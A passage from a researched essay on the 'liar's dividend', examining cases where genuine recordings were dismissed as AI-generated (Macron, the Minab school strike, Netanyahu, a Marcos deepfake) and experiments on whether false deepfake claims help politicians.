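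AsiaOne's *Macron slams as 'stupid' claims by Trump and others blaming Muslim migrants* (2026), a later version of the Associated Press story, reports that the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, offered to have his office give the countries concerned "the necessary clarification". That might have helped an embassy, but it was not much use to someone who had seen a clip on their phone and wondered whether it was one of the fakes.

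Some fakes did exist. Two days before Macron spoke, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact had shown in *Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower* (2026) that a widely shared picture of a protest with fireworks and Palestinian flags was AI-generated. The picture contained a SynthID watermark, an invisible signal that some AI companies add to what their software makes.

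Another picture seemed to show an elderly couple stripped to their underwear by rioters near the presidential palace. In *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*, Summers found the same kind of watermark in it, and OpenAI's verification tool traced it to OpenAI software. An Israeli account had posted it on the day of the riots, and the account's user confirmed to the BBC that it was AI-generated. The Paris prosecutor's office had received no report of such an attack. Summers also examined an aerial view of Paris in flames that was missing the Seine.

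Anonymous accounts were not the only ones spreading such pictures. Loupia (2026), in *Pancartes truffées de fautes, Panthère rose, personnes âgées dénudées*, reported that accounts with large followings mixed AI-made or AI-altered pictures with real photographs of the protests, and that elected politicians and a police union shared them without checking.

Macron's claim that such images existed was therefore true. Like the claim about non-black ravens, it was also unfalsifiable, because one example proves it and no number of genuine videos could refute it. This becomes a problem when listeners apply the claim to a particular clip. Popular AI reproduces a post about Marseille with 47.8 million views. A viewer can't tell from Macron's words whether he had that video in mind. Anyone who wants it to be fake can assume that he did, and if it proves to be real, nobody can say that Macron was wrong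 about it.

A listener who hadn't realised that people were faking scenes from these riots learned from his remark that somebody had the means and motive to do so. She should therefore trust riot footage from unknown accounts a little less, but she has hardly any new reason to doubt a news agency's pictures.

Equating Macron with Assad would be unfair. In these reports, Macron never calls a real recording fake. He did not deny the riots either, though he could hardly have done so with thousands of shops damaged. According to Xinhua, he also said he had no evidence of foreign interference in the unrest itself, when blaming foreigners would have been convenient. Of the four conditions, he clearly met only the one about naming nothing. He did, however, conflate two largely separate questions, whether some pictures were fake and whether migrants led the rioting. As Popular AI notes, even genuine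 footage of violence doesn't establish who took part or why.

Popular AI proposes that officials who call something fake should name the clip, give a method of verification that others can repeat, and issue a correction if they are wrong. Macron could have named the Eiffel Tower picture and mentioned its watermark in one sentence. An official who does this also finds it harder to dismiss the next clip without checking it.

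### Couldn't officials always stonewall?

A sceptic might reply that officials never needed AI for any of this, since they could always refuse to comment, close the site, lose the file or call the witness a liar. Assad didn't need it in 2017. Control over access and freedom from consequences don't depend on generative AI, and an official who has plenty of both has little need to say anything.

Stonewalling works mainly by keeping evidence from coming out, so it is much more effective for events in a sealed prison than on a street full of phones. Once millions of people have watched a video, a minister who says "no comment" leaves it as the only account of what happened. Claiming that the video is AI-generated gives him a reply. The officials who gain most from this claim are therefore probably those who can't stop people filming, rather than dictators, who have other methods.

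Fakes that are easy to make also make an official's claim that footage is fake easier to believe, because he no longer has to suggest who could have forged it. Such a claim was always logically possible, but it used to sound desperate.

Technology has also made it easier for honest officials to support their claims. Full Fact published its finding about the Eiffel Tower picture two days after the riots. When someone can check an image that quickly, an official who calls it AI without offering evidence deserves less benefit of the doubt. But some generators add no watermark, so an honest official will sometimes have no evidence to offer.

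## Which real recordings have been called AI, and how were the disputes settled?

A dispute over a single file is usually easier to settle than one over a remark like Macron's, because investigators know what to check. One of the best documented examples comes from Minab, a city in southern Iran, where a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives two counts of the dead: Bloomberg's figure of 123 children, and the local prosecutor's total of 156 people, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers.

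People then dismissed pictures related to the attack as fake for opposite political reasons. Some opponents of the Iranian government rejected a photograph of the graves, and the American president cast doubt on pictures of the missile.

### The graves at Minab

Days after the strike, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately and wrongly called it AI-generated (Alimardani and Rigot, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, 2026). According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* (2026), Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok misattributed the photograph to disasters in Turkey or Indonesia.

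These claims contradict each other, since a picture can't be both AI-generated and a real photograph of a Turkish cemetery. But someone who wanted to ignore the graves could use either one, and a person scrolling past would probably remember only the claim that the picture wasn't from Minab.

Researchers confirmed that the image of the graves was real by matching its location to satellite images and checking other visual evidence. The location match disproves the claims that it was taken in Turkey or Indonesia. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the image was AI-generated, because a fake can have a real background, so an investigator would also want satellite images that show the graves themselves. Satellite images are useful here because the Iranian foreign ministry didn't take them. The Associated Press dated the digging of the graves to 2 March, and the incident database dates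 the chatbots' errors to 17 March, so people were still getting wrong answers about two weeks after the graves were dug.

It was reasonable to be suspicious of the photograph at first. Iran's government wanted the world to see the graves, had spent years dismissing evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, and circulated fakes during the war. Metodo Viral's *Netanyahu Posts Proof-of-Life Video as AI Sows Doubt About What Is Real* (2026), an article on a marketing site, describes a picture of a child's bloodied backpack that the Iranian embassy in Austria published. Google's detector showed that Google's image generator had made it. A careful viewer should therefore have given little weight to any single picture from an Iranian official. But the opposition accounts claimed that this photograph was AI, and they needed evidence specific to it.

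A fake picture of the funeral, showing people leaning over body bags, was also circulating. The British MP Zarah Sultana was among those who shared it. Siwei Lyu, a forensics expert at the University at Buffalo, told Full Fact that several shrouds carried identical portraits and that some people in the background had nonsensical limbs. The earliest copy Full Fact found came from an account that said it had shared the AI picture "symbolically", to reflect the scale of the tragedy.

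People who shared the fake funeral may well have wanted to help the families, but they made the real graves easier to doubt by giving skeptics a proven fake about the same school. But the fake was not evidence that the strike hadn't happened, and Full Fact pointed out that satellite images showed several strikes and burn marks around the school.

### Trump and the missile fragments

The other dispute was about who fired the missile. In early March Donald Trump said that Iran had hit the school. US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, would not endorse his claim. It told The Intercept that comment would be "inappropriate" during an investigation (*U.S. Military Refuses to Endorse Trump Claim That Iran Bombed Girls' School*, 2026).

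By then there was much public evidence against Trump's claim. On 8 March Iran's semi-official Mehr News Agency posted a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school. The United States is the only country in the war that has Tomahawks, as Tuquero and Ramirez Uribe (2026) note in *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls’ school*. The New York Times (2026) verified the video, and its analysis indicated that a precision strike had damaged the school at about the same time as the attacks on the base. Eleven days after the strike, the newspaper also reported that the US military's preliminary inquiry pointed to US responsibility.

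The video is indirect evidence because it shows a Tomahawk hitting the base rather than the school. Some later evidence is also indirect. The research group Forensic Architecture analysed the attack with Sky News and found that a second wave of strikes hit the neighbourhood while families and rescuers were still there. Samaneh Moafi, who helps lead the group's research, told Democracy Now!, in *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be "AI"* (2026), that the outline of a Tomahawk is visible in footage of that second wave. It would be quite a coincidence if Iran had hit the school by accident just as American missiles were landing next door, though it remains possible.

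In June, Trump moved from blaming Iran to saying that nobody might ever find out who was at fault (Pamuk and Singh, 2026, *Trump says it may never be known who was at fault*). An Associated Press story carried by WDBO, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), also quotes him as saying, "I don't think it was us."

On 14 July, Trey Yingst of Fox News interviewed Trump at the White House. Yingst mentioned images of fragments that appeared to come from Tomahawks, and asked whether old intelligence or a mistake could have led to the strike. According to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026), Trump said it could have, but "it's also possible that those images that you have are AI generated". He said the Iranians were very good at this, and that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report.

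The remark was narrower than Democracy Now!'s headline suggests. Yingst had asked about missile fragments, and Trump said only that the pictures of them could be fake, which is not evidence about these particular pictures. He did not deny that a missile had hit the school or that children had died. He also applied the doubt selectively, since a few sentences later he cited mass graves "that we've seen" as evidence of the Iranian government's killings.

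Even if the fragment pictures were fake, the case against the United States would still be strong, because it also rests on satellite images, the timing of the strikes, the Tomahawk videos and the military's preliminary finding. That finding is probably the best evidence, because the military did not want to blame itself for killing schoolchildren and nobody can dismiss its conclusion as an AI image.

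The Pentagon has not published a full account. The head of Central Command said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). According to Egypt Independent (2026), members of Congress say that the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that Central Command had kept it since. In June, when the report may have been about to become classified, a Pentagon spokesperson told reporters that the matter was still under investigation.

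On 15 October DeCamp relayed a Bloomberg report that advisers to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told Pentagon colleagues the investigation's findings would not come out before the elections on 3 November. Officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months. It had found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on AI contributed to the attack. Bloomberg had also established that Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the US was responsible, which the administration still hadn't admitted seven and a half months after the strike.

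Within two weeks, journalists and researchers had established fairly well who was responsible, without any help from the people who knew. But they can't supply an official admission, and as long as the Pentagon withholds its report, Trump can keep saying that nobody knows.

### Six fingers and a misspelled blanket

In March 2026, as rumours of his death spread online, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video address. Accounts with ties to Iran called it AI-generated, and many users said they could see a sixth finger on his hand. One post on X passed 2 million views. Metodo Viral reports that the fact-checkers Snopes and Newsweek quickly found the video authentic.

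Two days after the address, Netanyahu posted another video, from a café, in which he held up both hands to show five fingers on each. This was weak evidence on its own because AI can generate such a video. Some users showed this by posting AI clips of the same scene, including one with Netanyahu in a sports jersey. The café's own photographs of the visit were better evidence because they were blurrier and less posed, and came from a business rather than from his office, though a determined sceptic could still suspect the café of helping to fake the visit.

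The doubters then said that someone had made the café video from a photograph taken in 2024. This was wrong, because the café opened only in the summer of 2025. The Iranian news agency Tasnim kept encouraging the doubts anyway, and more than 100,000 people saw a post by Grok that called Netanyahu's video a deepfake.

Iranians had some reason to suspect Israeli videos in general. The Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital threats, had found that an Israeli-backed campaign used AI-generated videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. In Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026), the researcher Alberto Fittarelli says the prime minister's trouble shows that "the risk cuts both ways". But the campaign was not evidence of how many fingers appeared in the disputed video.

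Extra fingers used to be a good sign of AI because older image generators often drew hands badly. Better generators now draw five fingers, so viewers who count fingers will miss their fakes. They may also mistake real footage for AI, because a real hand can seem to have six fingers in a blurred frame.

Garbled writing is another well-known sign of AI images. Saeed Ismail was 22 when the war forced him out of northern Gaza, and he went online to raise money to feed his family. Accounts on the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the English lettering on his blanket made no sense. Alimardani and Rigot explain that mass-produced textiles often carry misspelled English as decoration. Viewers who had spent the year learning to spot AI pictures took the lettering as strong evidence against him because they weren't familiar with such textiles.

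Ismail spent hours arguing that he was a real person, and it isn't clear that anyone ever convinced his accusers. Fact-checkers and a national press took up Netanyahu's case within days, and he could survive a week of rumours. Ismail needed strangers to trust him enough to send money, and a donor with even slight doubts could easily give to someone else.

His accusers may have been sincere. People do invent victims to collect donations, and donors are right to look for signs of fraud. But the accusers treated one odd detail as close to proof without asking how often real blankets have nonsense on them.

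### A protester in Iran and a boat from Venezuela

Before the war, during protests against Iran's government, a video showed a man sitting peacefully in the street while heavily armed police advanced on him. It reminded many viewers of the man who stood in front of the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989. People sympathetic to the Iranian government said the video was AI-generated. Metodo Viral reports that the New York Times confirmed with footage from several angles that the video was authentic.

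Footage from several angles is good evidence if different people filmed it. The denial may still have sounded plausible because AI-generated videos about Iran were circulating at the same time, some of them from the Israeli-backed campaign. The denial also suited a government that, as Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights organisation WITNESS points out, cut off the internet in January and tried to block documentation of protesters' deaths. Two months later, the same government needed foreigners to believe its photograph of the graves at Minab. Alimardani thinks the government had created the doubt that others then used against it.

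In September 2025, Trump posted a video of an American strike on a boat that he said was carrying drugs from Venezuela, and said the strike had killed 11 people. Freddy Ñáñez, Venezuela's communications minister, said the video was AI-generated. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Accused of Sharing Bogus Video of Deadly Drug Boat Strike* (2025), Ñáñez complained that the explosion looked like a "cartoonish" animation and that the water looked unnatural. Within about a day of posting the boat video, Trump himself called the White House window video AI.

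Ñáñez did part of what a responsible critic should do by naming one video and giving reasons that others could examine. Reuters ran its own checks and found no evidence of manipulation, though it called verification "an ongoing process". Its finding is weaker than confirmation that the video was real, because a good fake might also pass the checks.

The Americans had openly said they carried out the strike, which supports the video because governments rarely claim killings they did not carry out. But they do sometimes exaggerate military successes, so the original file or a witness from the area would have helped. Neither the Reuters check nor the admission settled whether the people on the boat were drug smugglers. John Feeley, a former American ambassador, said the strike did not fit the usual Coast Guard practice for stopping such boats, an objection that assumes the video is real. His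 objection was arguably more serious than the complaint that the water looked cartoonish, and the dispute over the water did nothing to support it.

### A denial that proved correct

Officials are sometimes right when they call a video fake. On 22 July 2024, the day Philippine President Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos gave his annual address to Congress, a video appeared of a man who looked like him sniffing white powder. Claire Contreras, a vlogger known as Maharlika, released it at a political event in Los Angeles attended by allies of former president Rodrigo Duterte. Filipinos call it the polvoron video, after a powdery sweet whose name had become a euphemism for cocaine. Before the release, Harry Roque, a Duterte ally, had told supporters that the video was not AI and had been authenticated.

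The next day the cybercrime offices of the national police and the National Bureau of Investigation announced that the man was "definitely not" Marcos, because his facial features differed. Outsiders had reason to be cautious about this announcement, since both agencies belong to the government Marcos heads and would have been under pressure to say the same about a real video.

Three days after the release, the news site Rappler published the result of a commercial detector, which gave 81.8% confidence that someone had swapped a face. That is suggestive but not conclusive, because detectors can perform very badly on unfamiliar footage. In September the fact-checking group Vera Files sent the video, including a sharper version that Contreras had published in August, to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit in India, whose analysts also found signs of a face swap. Their finding came eight weeks after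 the video first appeared, much later than the agencies' verdict, but it deserves much more trust because Vera Files and the analysts didn't work for Marcos.

Contreras rejected these findings. She held up a printed report of five tests that supposedly showed the video had not been tampered with, but she didn't name the experts or the software. Anyone who says a video is genuine should meet the same standard as an official who says it is fake, and an anonymous report doesn't meet it.

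The government could also bring charges, unlike Netanyahu's fact-checkers and Ismail. In April 2025 the National Bureau of Investigation filed charges against Contreras that included cyber libel, inciting to sedition and computer-related forgery, and it accused Roque of inciting to sedition. Such prosecutions may deter people from making fakes, but a government could also threaten the same sedition charge over a real video before any independent analyst has examined it.

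No report on these disputes mentions a retraction by the person who was wrong. Contreras stood by her video, Netanyahu's doubters raised a new objection, and Trump replaced one explanation of Minab with another. Some of the anonymous accounts may have quietly deleted their posts, which nobody would have reported.

### Why famous cases can't show how often denials are true

Most of these recordings were genuine, but reporters don't pick their cases at random, so this doesn't show that most AI dismissals are false. Reporters cover it when strangers dismiss a real image of a dead child's grave as AI, but not when someone correctly identifies an AI picture of a kitten, which surely happens far more often.

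Suppose people dismiss 1,000 recordings as AI in a month, and they are right about 900 of them. Journalists cover 50 of the 100 false dismissals, because a wronged victim or a lying official makes a good story, but only 9 of the 900 correct ones. Someone who read all 59 stories would think that about 85% of AI dismissals are false, when the true figure is 10%. These numbers are invented, but the bias they illustrate is real and can be very large.

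Fact-checkers spend much of their time on viral fakes, like the funeral picture that Zarah Sultana shared, so a reader who relied on their archives might make the opposite mistake and think "it's AI" is a very safe guess.

Famous cases also give too optimistic a picture of how well disputes get settled. We know the graves photograph was real because somebody had the skill and time to check it. If an official dismisses a real video as AI and nobody proves him wrong, the video won't appear on lists of real recordings that were called AI. It will be listed as a fake or, more likely, not at all. Fittarelli remarks that verifying everything is exhausting and that not everyone has the means to do it. A photograph posted by a foreign minister during a war will attract investigators from several countries, but a clip of one officer hitting one protester may attract none.

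Nobody seems to have a representative count of how often disputed recordings prove genuine. The best source would be an organisation that records every file it receives, whatever the result. WITNESS runs one such service, the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspicious files from journalists and human rights workers to forensic specialists. Its caseload would avoid the bias towards cases that make good stories, if it included those the specialists couldn't resolve. It would still leave out the easy cases, because journalists who can spot a fake themselves, or phone the person who filmed a real video, have no reason to ask for help.

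Even a perfect count of how often people are right to call something AI would combine claims from very different people. When a ministry says that a video of an officer hitting a protester is AI, a viewer needs to know how often ministries are right about videos of their own police. She can't learn that from an average that includes ordinary internet users' claims about unrelated videos.

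## Do politicians gain by calling a real recording fake?

Jim Fouts won another term as mayor after years of denying that the voice on the tapes was his. He might have won by more if he had apologised, or by the same margin if he had said nothing. Researchers can test whether a denial helps by randomly assigning people to two groups, showing both groups the same scandal, and showing only one group the denial. A large difference in what the groups then think of the politician is probably due to the denial.

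Schiff and colleagues ran the largest set of such tests, five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some participants watched a clip of about ten seconds and others read a transcript. Many then read a statement in which the politician dismissed the story as false or the video as a deepfake. The researchers had written these statements and told participants so at the end.

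### Sowing doubt and blaming enemies

The false claim came in two versions. In the first, which the researchers call "informational uncertainty," the politician stresses how hard it is to know what is true these days. They modelled it partly on Bashar al-Assad's remark that anyone can forge anything. In the second, "oppositional rallying," the politician blames his enemies for the story, which gives his supporters a reason to defend him. Fouts did this when he accused opponents of releasing "phony tapes" to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony.

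Participants rated how strongly they agreed that they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into one score. When the scandal was presented in writing, the uncertainty claim raised the score by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group that heard no reply to about that group's 58th percentile, which is a fair amount for one short statement.

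The uncertainty claim and the attack on opponents both worked on nearly everyone, though Schiff and colleagues had expected the first to work best on independents and the second on the politician's own party. Their *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”* gives detailed answers from one of the November 2022 experiments. When the politician ignored a scandal reported in text, 23% of participants from his own party said they would support him. That rose to 40% if he invoked uncertainty and 36% if he blamed his opponents. Very few members of the other party came to support him, but the share of them who strongly rejected him fell from 72% to between 55% and 59%. Milder dislike may not win him votes, but it might make them less eager to demand his resignation.

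### Video was harder to deny

The same claims mostly failed to raise support when the evidence was video. Two of the experiments tested both versions against video, and support did not rise significantly in three of the four tests. In the fourth, in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

The claim may still work against video despite the three failures. In the November 2022 experiment, the uncertainty claim raised the politician's score, leaving out donations, by 0.06, with a margin of error of about 0.10 either way, so the true effect could be zero or as much as 0.17. In the one success, the gain on the same measure was 0.15, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred tests.

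Blaming opponents worked on video in 2022 after failing in 2021. Over that time, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* suggests that false claims may work better as awareness grows. But then the uncertainty claim should have improved too, and it still showed no clear gain. The second experiment also used a more attentive group of participants and took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high. Schiff and colleagues could not tell which of these differences mattered.

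Party loyalty can make people doubt a video before the politician says anything. In experiments from autumn 2020, reported in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) found that people often mistook authentic scandal videos of their own party's politicians for deepfakes. In WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, Lucas attributes this to people doubting any scandal that reflects badly on their side, whatever the evidence. When a politician blames the other party, some viewers therefore already suspect that the claim is true.

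The wording may also have made the claim that the video was fake harder to accept. Participants who had watched the clip had to believe that someone had forged it, while those who had read a transcript only had to believe that a story was false, which could mean that a reporter had made a mistake.

### Did people stop believing the scandal?

A politician could gain support because people no longer think he said the words, or because they like to see him fight back. Three of the experiments showed no significant change in belief, even though support rose after written scandals. But the question, whether participants believed "the story about the politician", was ambiguous, because someone who had just read his denial might have wondered which story that meant.

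The fifth experiment used only written scandals and instead measured whether participants thought the politician "really said" the offensive words. Of those who saw no reply, 44% thought he had, compared with 36% after the uncertainty claim and 35% after the attack on opponents. So the claim changed what roughly one in twelve participants believed about the event. People who believed his denial also tended to support him more, but that could be because they already liked him.

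The researchers also expected these claims to reduce trust in the media, but found no significant effect compared with silence. Trust had little room to fall, since only 23% to 33% of those who saw no reply said they trusted the media. One statement from a retired politician is also a weak test of what years of such statements might do.

### Does mentioning fakes add anything to a denial?

If the liar's dividend depends on the public knowing about fakes, a politician who calls a real recording fake should do better than one who simply says "I didn't do it". Comparing him with a politician who says nothing can't show this, because any reply might be better than none.

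In October 2021, Schiff and colleagues tested whether a politician facing a scandal does better by invoking uncertainty than by flatly denying the story or apologising. The study had 2,996 participants and used only written accounts of scandals. Invoking uncertainty did better than apologising by 0.10 standard deviations, but better than flat denial by only 0.06. The p-value for the smaller gap was 0.167, which means that a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in six if the two replies worked equally well.

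The experiment gives no good evidence that talk of misinformation helped the politician more than an ordinary lie would have, and this is the weakest point in the case for a liar's dividend. An advantage is still possible, since the margin of error runs from slightly below zero to about 0.15. Schiff and colleagues also suggest that plain denials may work better than they used to because the public already has fakes in mind. Testing that would require an identical experiment from thirty years ago for comparison.

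Participants also trusted the media less after the uncertainty claim than after the apology, by 0.12 standard deviations. The claim did not lower trust when the researchers compared it with silence, so the most likely explanation is that the apology raised trust by confirming that the press had got the story right.

With video, calling the recording fake might add much more to a plain denial, because it also explains the footage. Neither Schiff and colleagues nor the later German experiment compared these two responses to video.

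### A German experiment in which the lie worked

*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) did find that politicians gained by calling a real video fake. The researchers ran the experiment in early 2024 with 182 participants in Germany, 63% of them students. Each participant watched a real clip of one of two American state politicians, Dade Phelan of Texas or Robin Comey of Connecticut, slurring their words during a speech. The researchers asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read a made-up reply in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

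Participants rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7. Phelan averaged 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology, and Comey averaged 4.07 after the claim and 3.01 after the apology. Overall, ratings were 1.22 points higher after the claim than after the apology. That difference is about one standard deviation, roughly ten times the advantage over an apology that Schiff and colleagues found for written scandals.

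Some of this is surely because apologising hurts the politician. Slurred speech can have an innocent cause, such as illness or exhaustion, and a viewer might give a stranger the benefit of the doubt, but that is much harder once the politician apologises. A politician who said "I was tired", or who said nothing, might have scored as well as the one who lied by calling the recording a deepfake.

Falsely calling the footage a deepfake made participants more suspicious of it. On a scale where 4 meant undecided and 7 meant technically manipulated, the claim raised the average rating from 4.09 to 5.21 for Phelan and from 3.32 to 4.12 for Comey. But Grohmann and colleagues estimated that only 0.20 of the 1.22-point gain in leadership ratings, or about a sixth, came through that suspicion.

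That share is a rough estimate. The researchers measured suspicion with a single question, and an imprecise measure tends to understate such a share. But some participants may have doubted the video because they thought well of the politician, which would inflate the share.

The average participant was undecided about whether Phelan's video was real, even after reading his apology for it. Participants had just read a definition of deepfakes, which may have led them to suspect that the video was one.

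### Why the experiments disagree

The table shows the result of each comparison in standard deviations. A positive number means the politician did better by calling the recording fake.

| Crying fake compared with | Written scandal | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Schiff and colleagues: 0.17 and 0.21 | Schiff and colleagues: no clear gain in three tests, 0.14 in one |
| An apology | Schiff and colleagues: 0.10 | Grohmann and colleagues: about 1 |
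| A plain denial | Schiff and colleagues: 0.06, possibly chance | Neither team tested this |

The two video results come from different rows, so they don't really contradict each other. Lying about a real recording can work much better for a politician than confessing, but no better than staying silent.

The studies also measured different outcomes. A student in Würzburg risks nothing by calling a Texan politician competent, while the American participants had to say whether they would vote for someone and give him money. The Germans also had no party loyalty to the politicians and would never live under their laws. Their judgments are therefore more impartial, but they provide little evidence of how the voters a politician needs to persuade would react.

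Familiarity probably also matters. Grohmann and colleagues point out that participants found half of the American videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have encountered before. Someone who saw a clip on the evening news years ago has good reason to reject the claim that it is a deepfake. One of the four politicians, congressman John Murtha, died in 2010, so any participant who remembered that knew he had never called anything a deepfake. A politician caught in a new video wouldn't face viewers who already knew the footage.

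Deepfakes were better known in early 2024 than in 2022, and they have improved a great deal since. No experiment on false denials from 2025 or 2026 seems to be widely known, so how current video generators affect a politician's chances of getting away with one is largely guesswork. Better fakes should make a false denial more believable, but many people still trust what they see. In Utah Valley University's *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security Phase II* (2026), 58.7% of participants were convinced that synthetic videos were real. People who believe fakes that easily may also keep believing a real video after a politician denies it.

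### Mubarak Ardol's leaked recording

Outside the laboratory, a false denial can be received very badly. In 2023, a few months into Sudan's civil war, a recording leaked of the politician Mubarak Ardol talking with two others, Nour al-Daem Taha and Abdelwahab Jameel. The three gave contentious opinions of the 2018 revolution and well-known political leaders. In July, Ardol posted a "joint public statement" with Taha on X, saying AI had produced the recording. He argued that samples of their voices were easy to get and that software could now imitate anyone, even the dead. Investigations found that the recording was authentic.

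*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) examined 105 of the most-liked comments under the post. Of these, 91.4% distrusted Ardol's claim and two (1.9%) accepted it. The most common reason given for distrust was that AI couldn't have made such a recording. One commenter mentioned the sound of a GPS in the background and a moment when two voices overlapped, which seemed beyond the software of the time. Another told Ardol that he was nobody, so there was no reason to fake his voice.

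The 91.4% is not an estimate of Sudanese opinion. People who comment on a politician's post are probably more political than those who don't, and ranking comments by likes favours views the crowd already holds. Mohamed also removed comments containing profanity, which may have excluded some of Ardol's angriest critics, and had to infer from each comment whether its writer believed the claim. There is also no comparison group. Ardol may have been so unpopular that no reply would have helped, and the denial could have won over people who never commented.

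The commenters may not have been good at telling real recordings from fakes either. Mohamed also studied replies to a post in which Jonny Gould, an Israeli news presenter, shared an AI-made recording of Sudan's army chief as if it were genuine. Of 106 comments, 82.1% correctly distrusted the post, but mainly because the commenters disliked Gould. Only about a tenth of the reasons Mohamed identified had to do with AI, and far more commenters attacked Gould's motives or defended the army.

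People were much more likely to believe an AI dismissal when they wanted it to be true. Supporters of the army spread a rumour that Hemedti, the commander of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that all later footage of him was fake, and prominent politicians repeated it. Mohamed cites a survey by the fact-checking organisation Beam Reports of 378 people who had heard the rumour and then seen a video of him. Although Hemedti was alive, 47.4% either disbelieved the video or weren't sure.

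### Can fact-checkers take the gain away?

In their second experiment, Schiff and colleagues showed some participants a short fact-check from a supposedly non-partisan organisation, which said there was evidence the politician had made the comments as originally reported. The uncertainty claim raised support for the politician by 0.077 standard deviations among participants who did not see the fact-check, but produced no gain among those who did (−0.012).

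This is encouraging, but there was very little gain to remove. The gain of 0.077 was only borderline significant and less than half the average across the experiments, and the scandals were again presented in text. The politician also didn't respond to the fact-check, as a real one would. Fewer than 2% of participants clicked on the links about spotting fake news that the researchers offered at the end.

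Research on actual deepfakes gives mixed results on how well fact-checks repair a politician's reputation. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) tested fake scandal videos on 2,085 people and found that journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage to the politician. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes another experiment in which fact-checks failed to undo all of the harm. If bad impressions are hard to remove, confirming a true scandal may be easier for a fact-checker than clearing an innocent politician. These results include no experiment that compares the two directly.

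Liars can also present a false accusation as a fact-check. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 Dutch participants a genuine video of the EU politician Frans Timmermans promoting the European Green Deal, a package of climate policies. Some then read an invented fact-check which said that the climate lobby had used AI to fake his words. Others read one which said only that the video contained inaccuracies. Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder one, but both reduced the video's credibility by about the same amount.

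The damage was still there three days later, though support for the Green Deal did not change. The size of the damage is uncertain because one of the three groups that had seen no accusation also gave the video unusually low ratings. Even so, a false accusation from an apparently neutral source lowered ratings of a real video, while politicians in the American experiments mostly failed to discredit real videos by calling them fake. Labels may have a similar effect. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study that put AI disclaimers on both real and fake videos and found that voters distrusted the labeled ones.

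A politician may therefore do better if the denial comes from a friendly website that looks like a fact-checker than if he issues it himself. Genuine fact-checkers need people to trust them and to see their corrections. In Sudan, people often accuse them of bias, and Mohamed says the biggest difficulty for Beam Reports is that its corrections reach fewer people than the fakes do.

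## Do people now doubt genuine recordings in general?

A politician who calls a video fake is much more likely to be believed if people already doubt most of what they watch. Researchers test for this general doubt by showing people a mix of real and AI-generated clips and asking which are which, but the results are easy to misread.

Suppose Ana and Ben each watch 100 real clips and 100 fakes. Ana says "fake" to 80 of the fakes and 60 of the real clips, while Ben says it to 40 of the fakes and 20 of the real clips. Both are right 60% of the time, so neither is better at telling real from fake. But Ana is sceptical of recordings in general, since she said "fake" 140 times, while Ben said it only 60 times and is rather trusting.

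Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure viewers' ability to tell fakes from real clips separately from their suspicion. The theory assumes that a viewer calls a clip fake when it looks fake enough. Sensitivity, written d′, is how much more fake the fakes look than the real clips, on average. The criterion, written c, is how fake a clip must look before the viewer calls it fake.

d′ = z(share of fakes called fake) − z(share of real clips called fake)

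c = −½ × [z(share of fakes called fake) + z(share of real clips called fake)]

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. Only c measures general scepticism, and it is negative when someone leans toward "fake" and positive when they lean toward "real". Ana and Ben both have a d′ of 0.59, but Ana's c is −0.55 and Ben's is +0.55.

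### A reported bias toward "AI"

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, concluded that viewers had "a general bias toward assuming synthetic origins". They showed 87 people 36 short, silent clips, half of them real, without telling them how many were AI-generated. The viewers recognised 64% of the real clips and an average of 57% of the AI clips across three methods of generation. They recognised 79% of the clips that software had animated from a still picture, 49% of those in which it had added invented surroundings to real footage, and 43% of those it had made from a written description.

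These totals don't show a general tendency to doubt real footage. The viewers answered "AI" for 36% of the real clips and 57% of the AI clips, or about 46% of all clips, when half were AI. That gives a d′ (ability to tell the two apart) of about 0.5 and a c (bias) of about +0.1, a very slight lean toward "real". They rejected over a third of the real clips because they were bad at the task, and they also mistook 43% of the AI clips for real.

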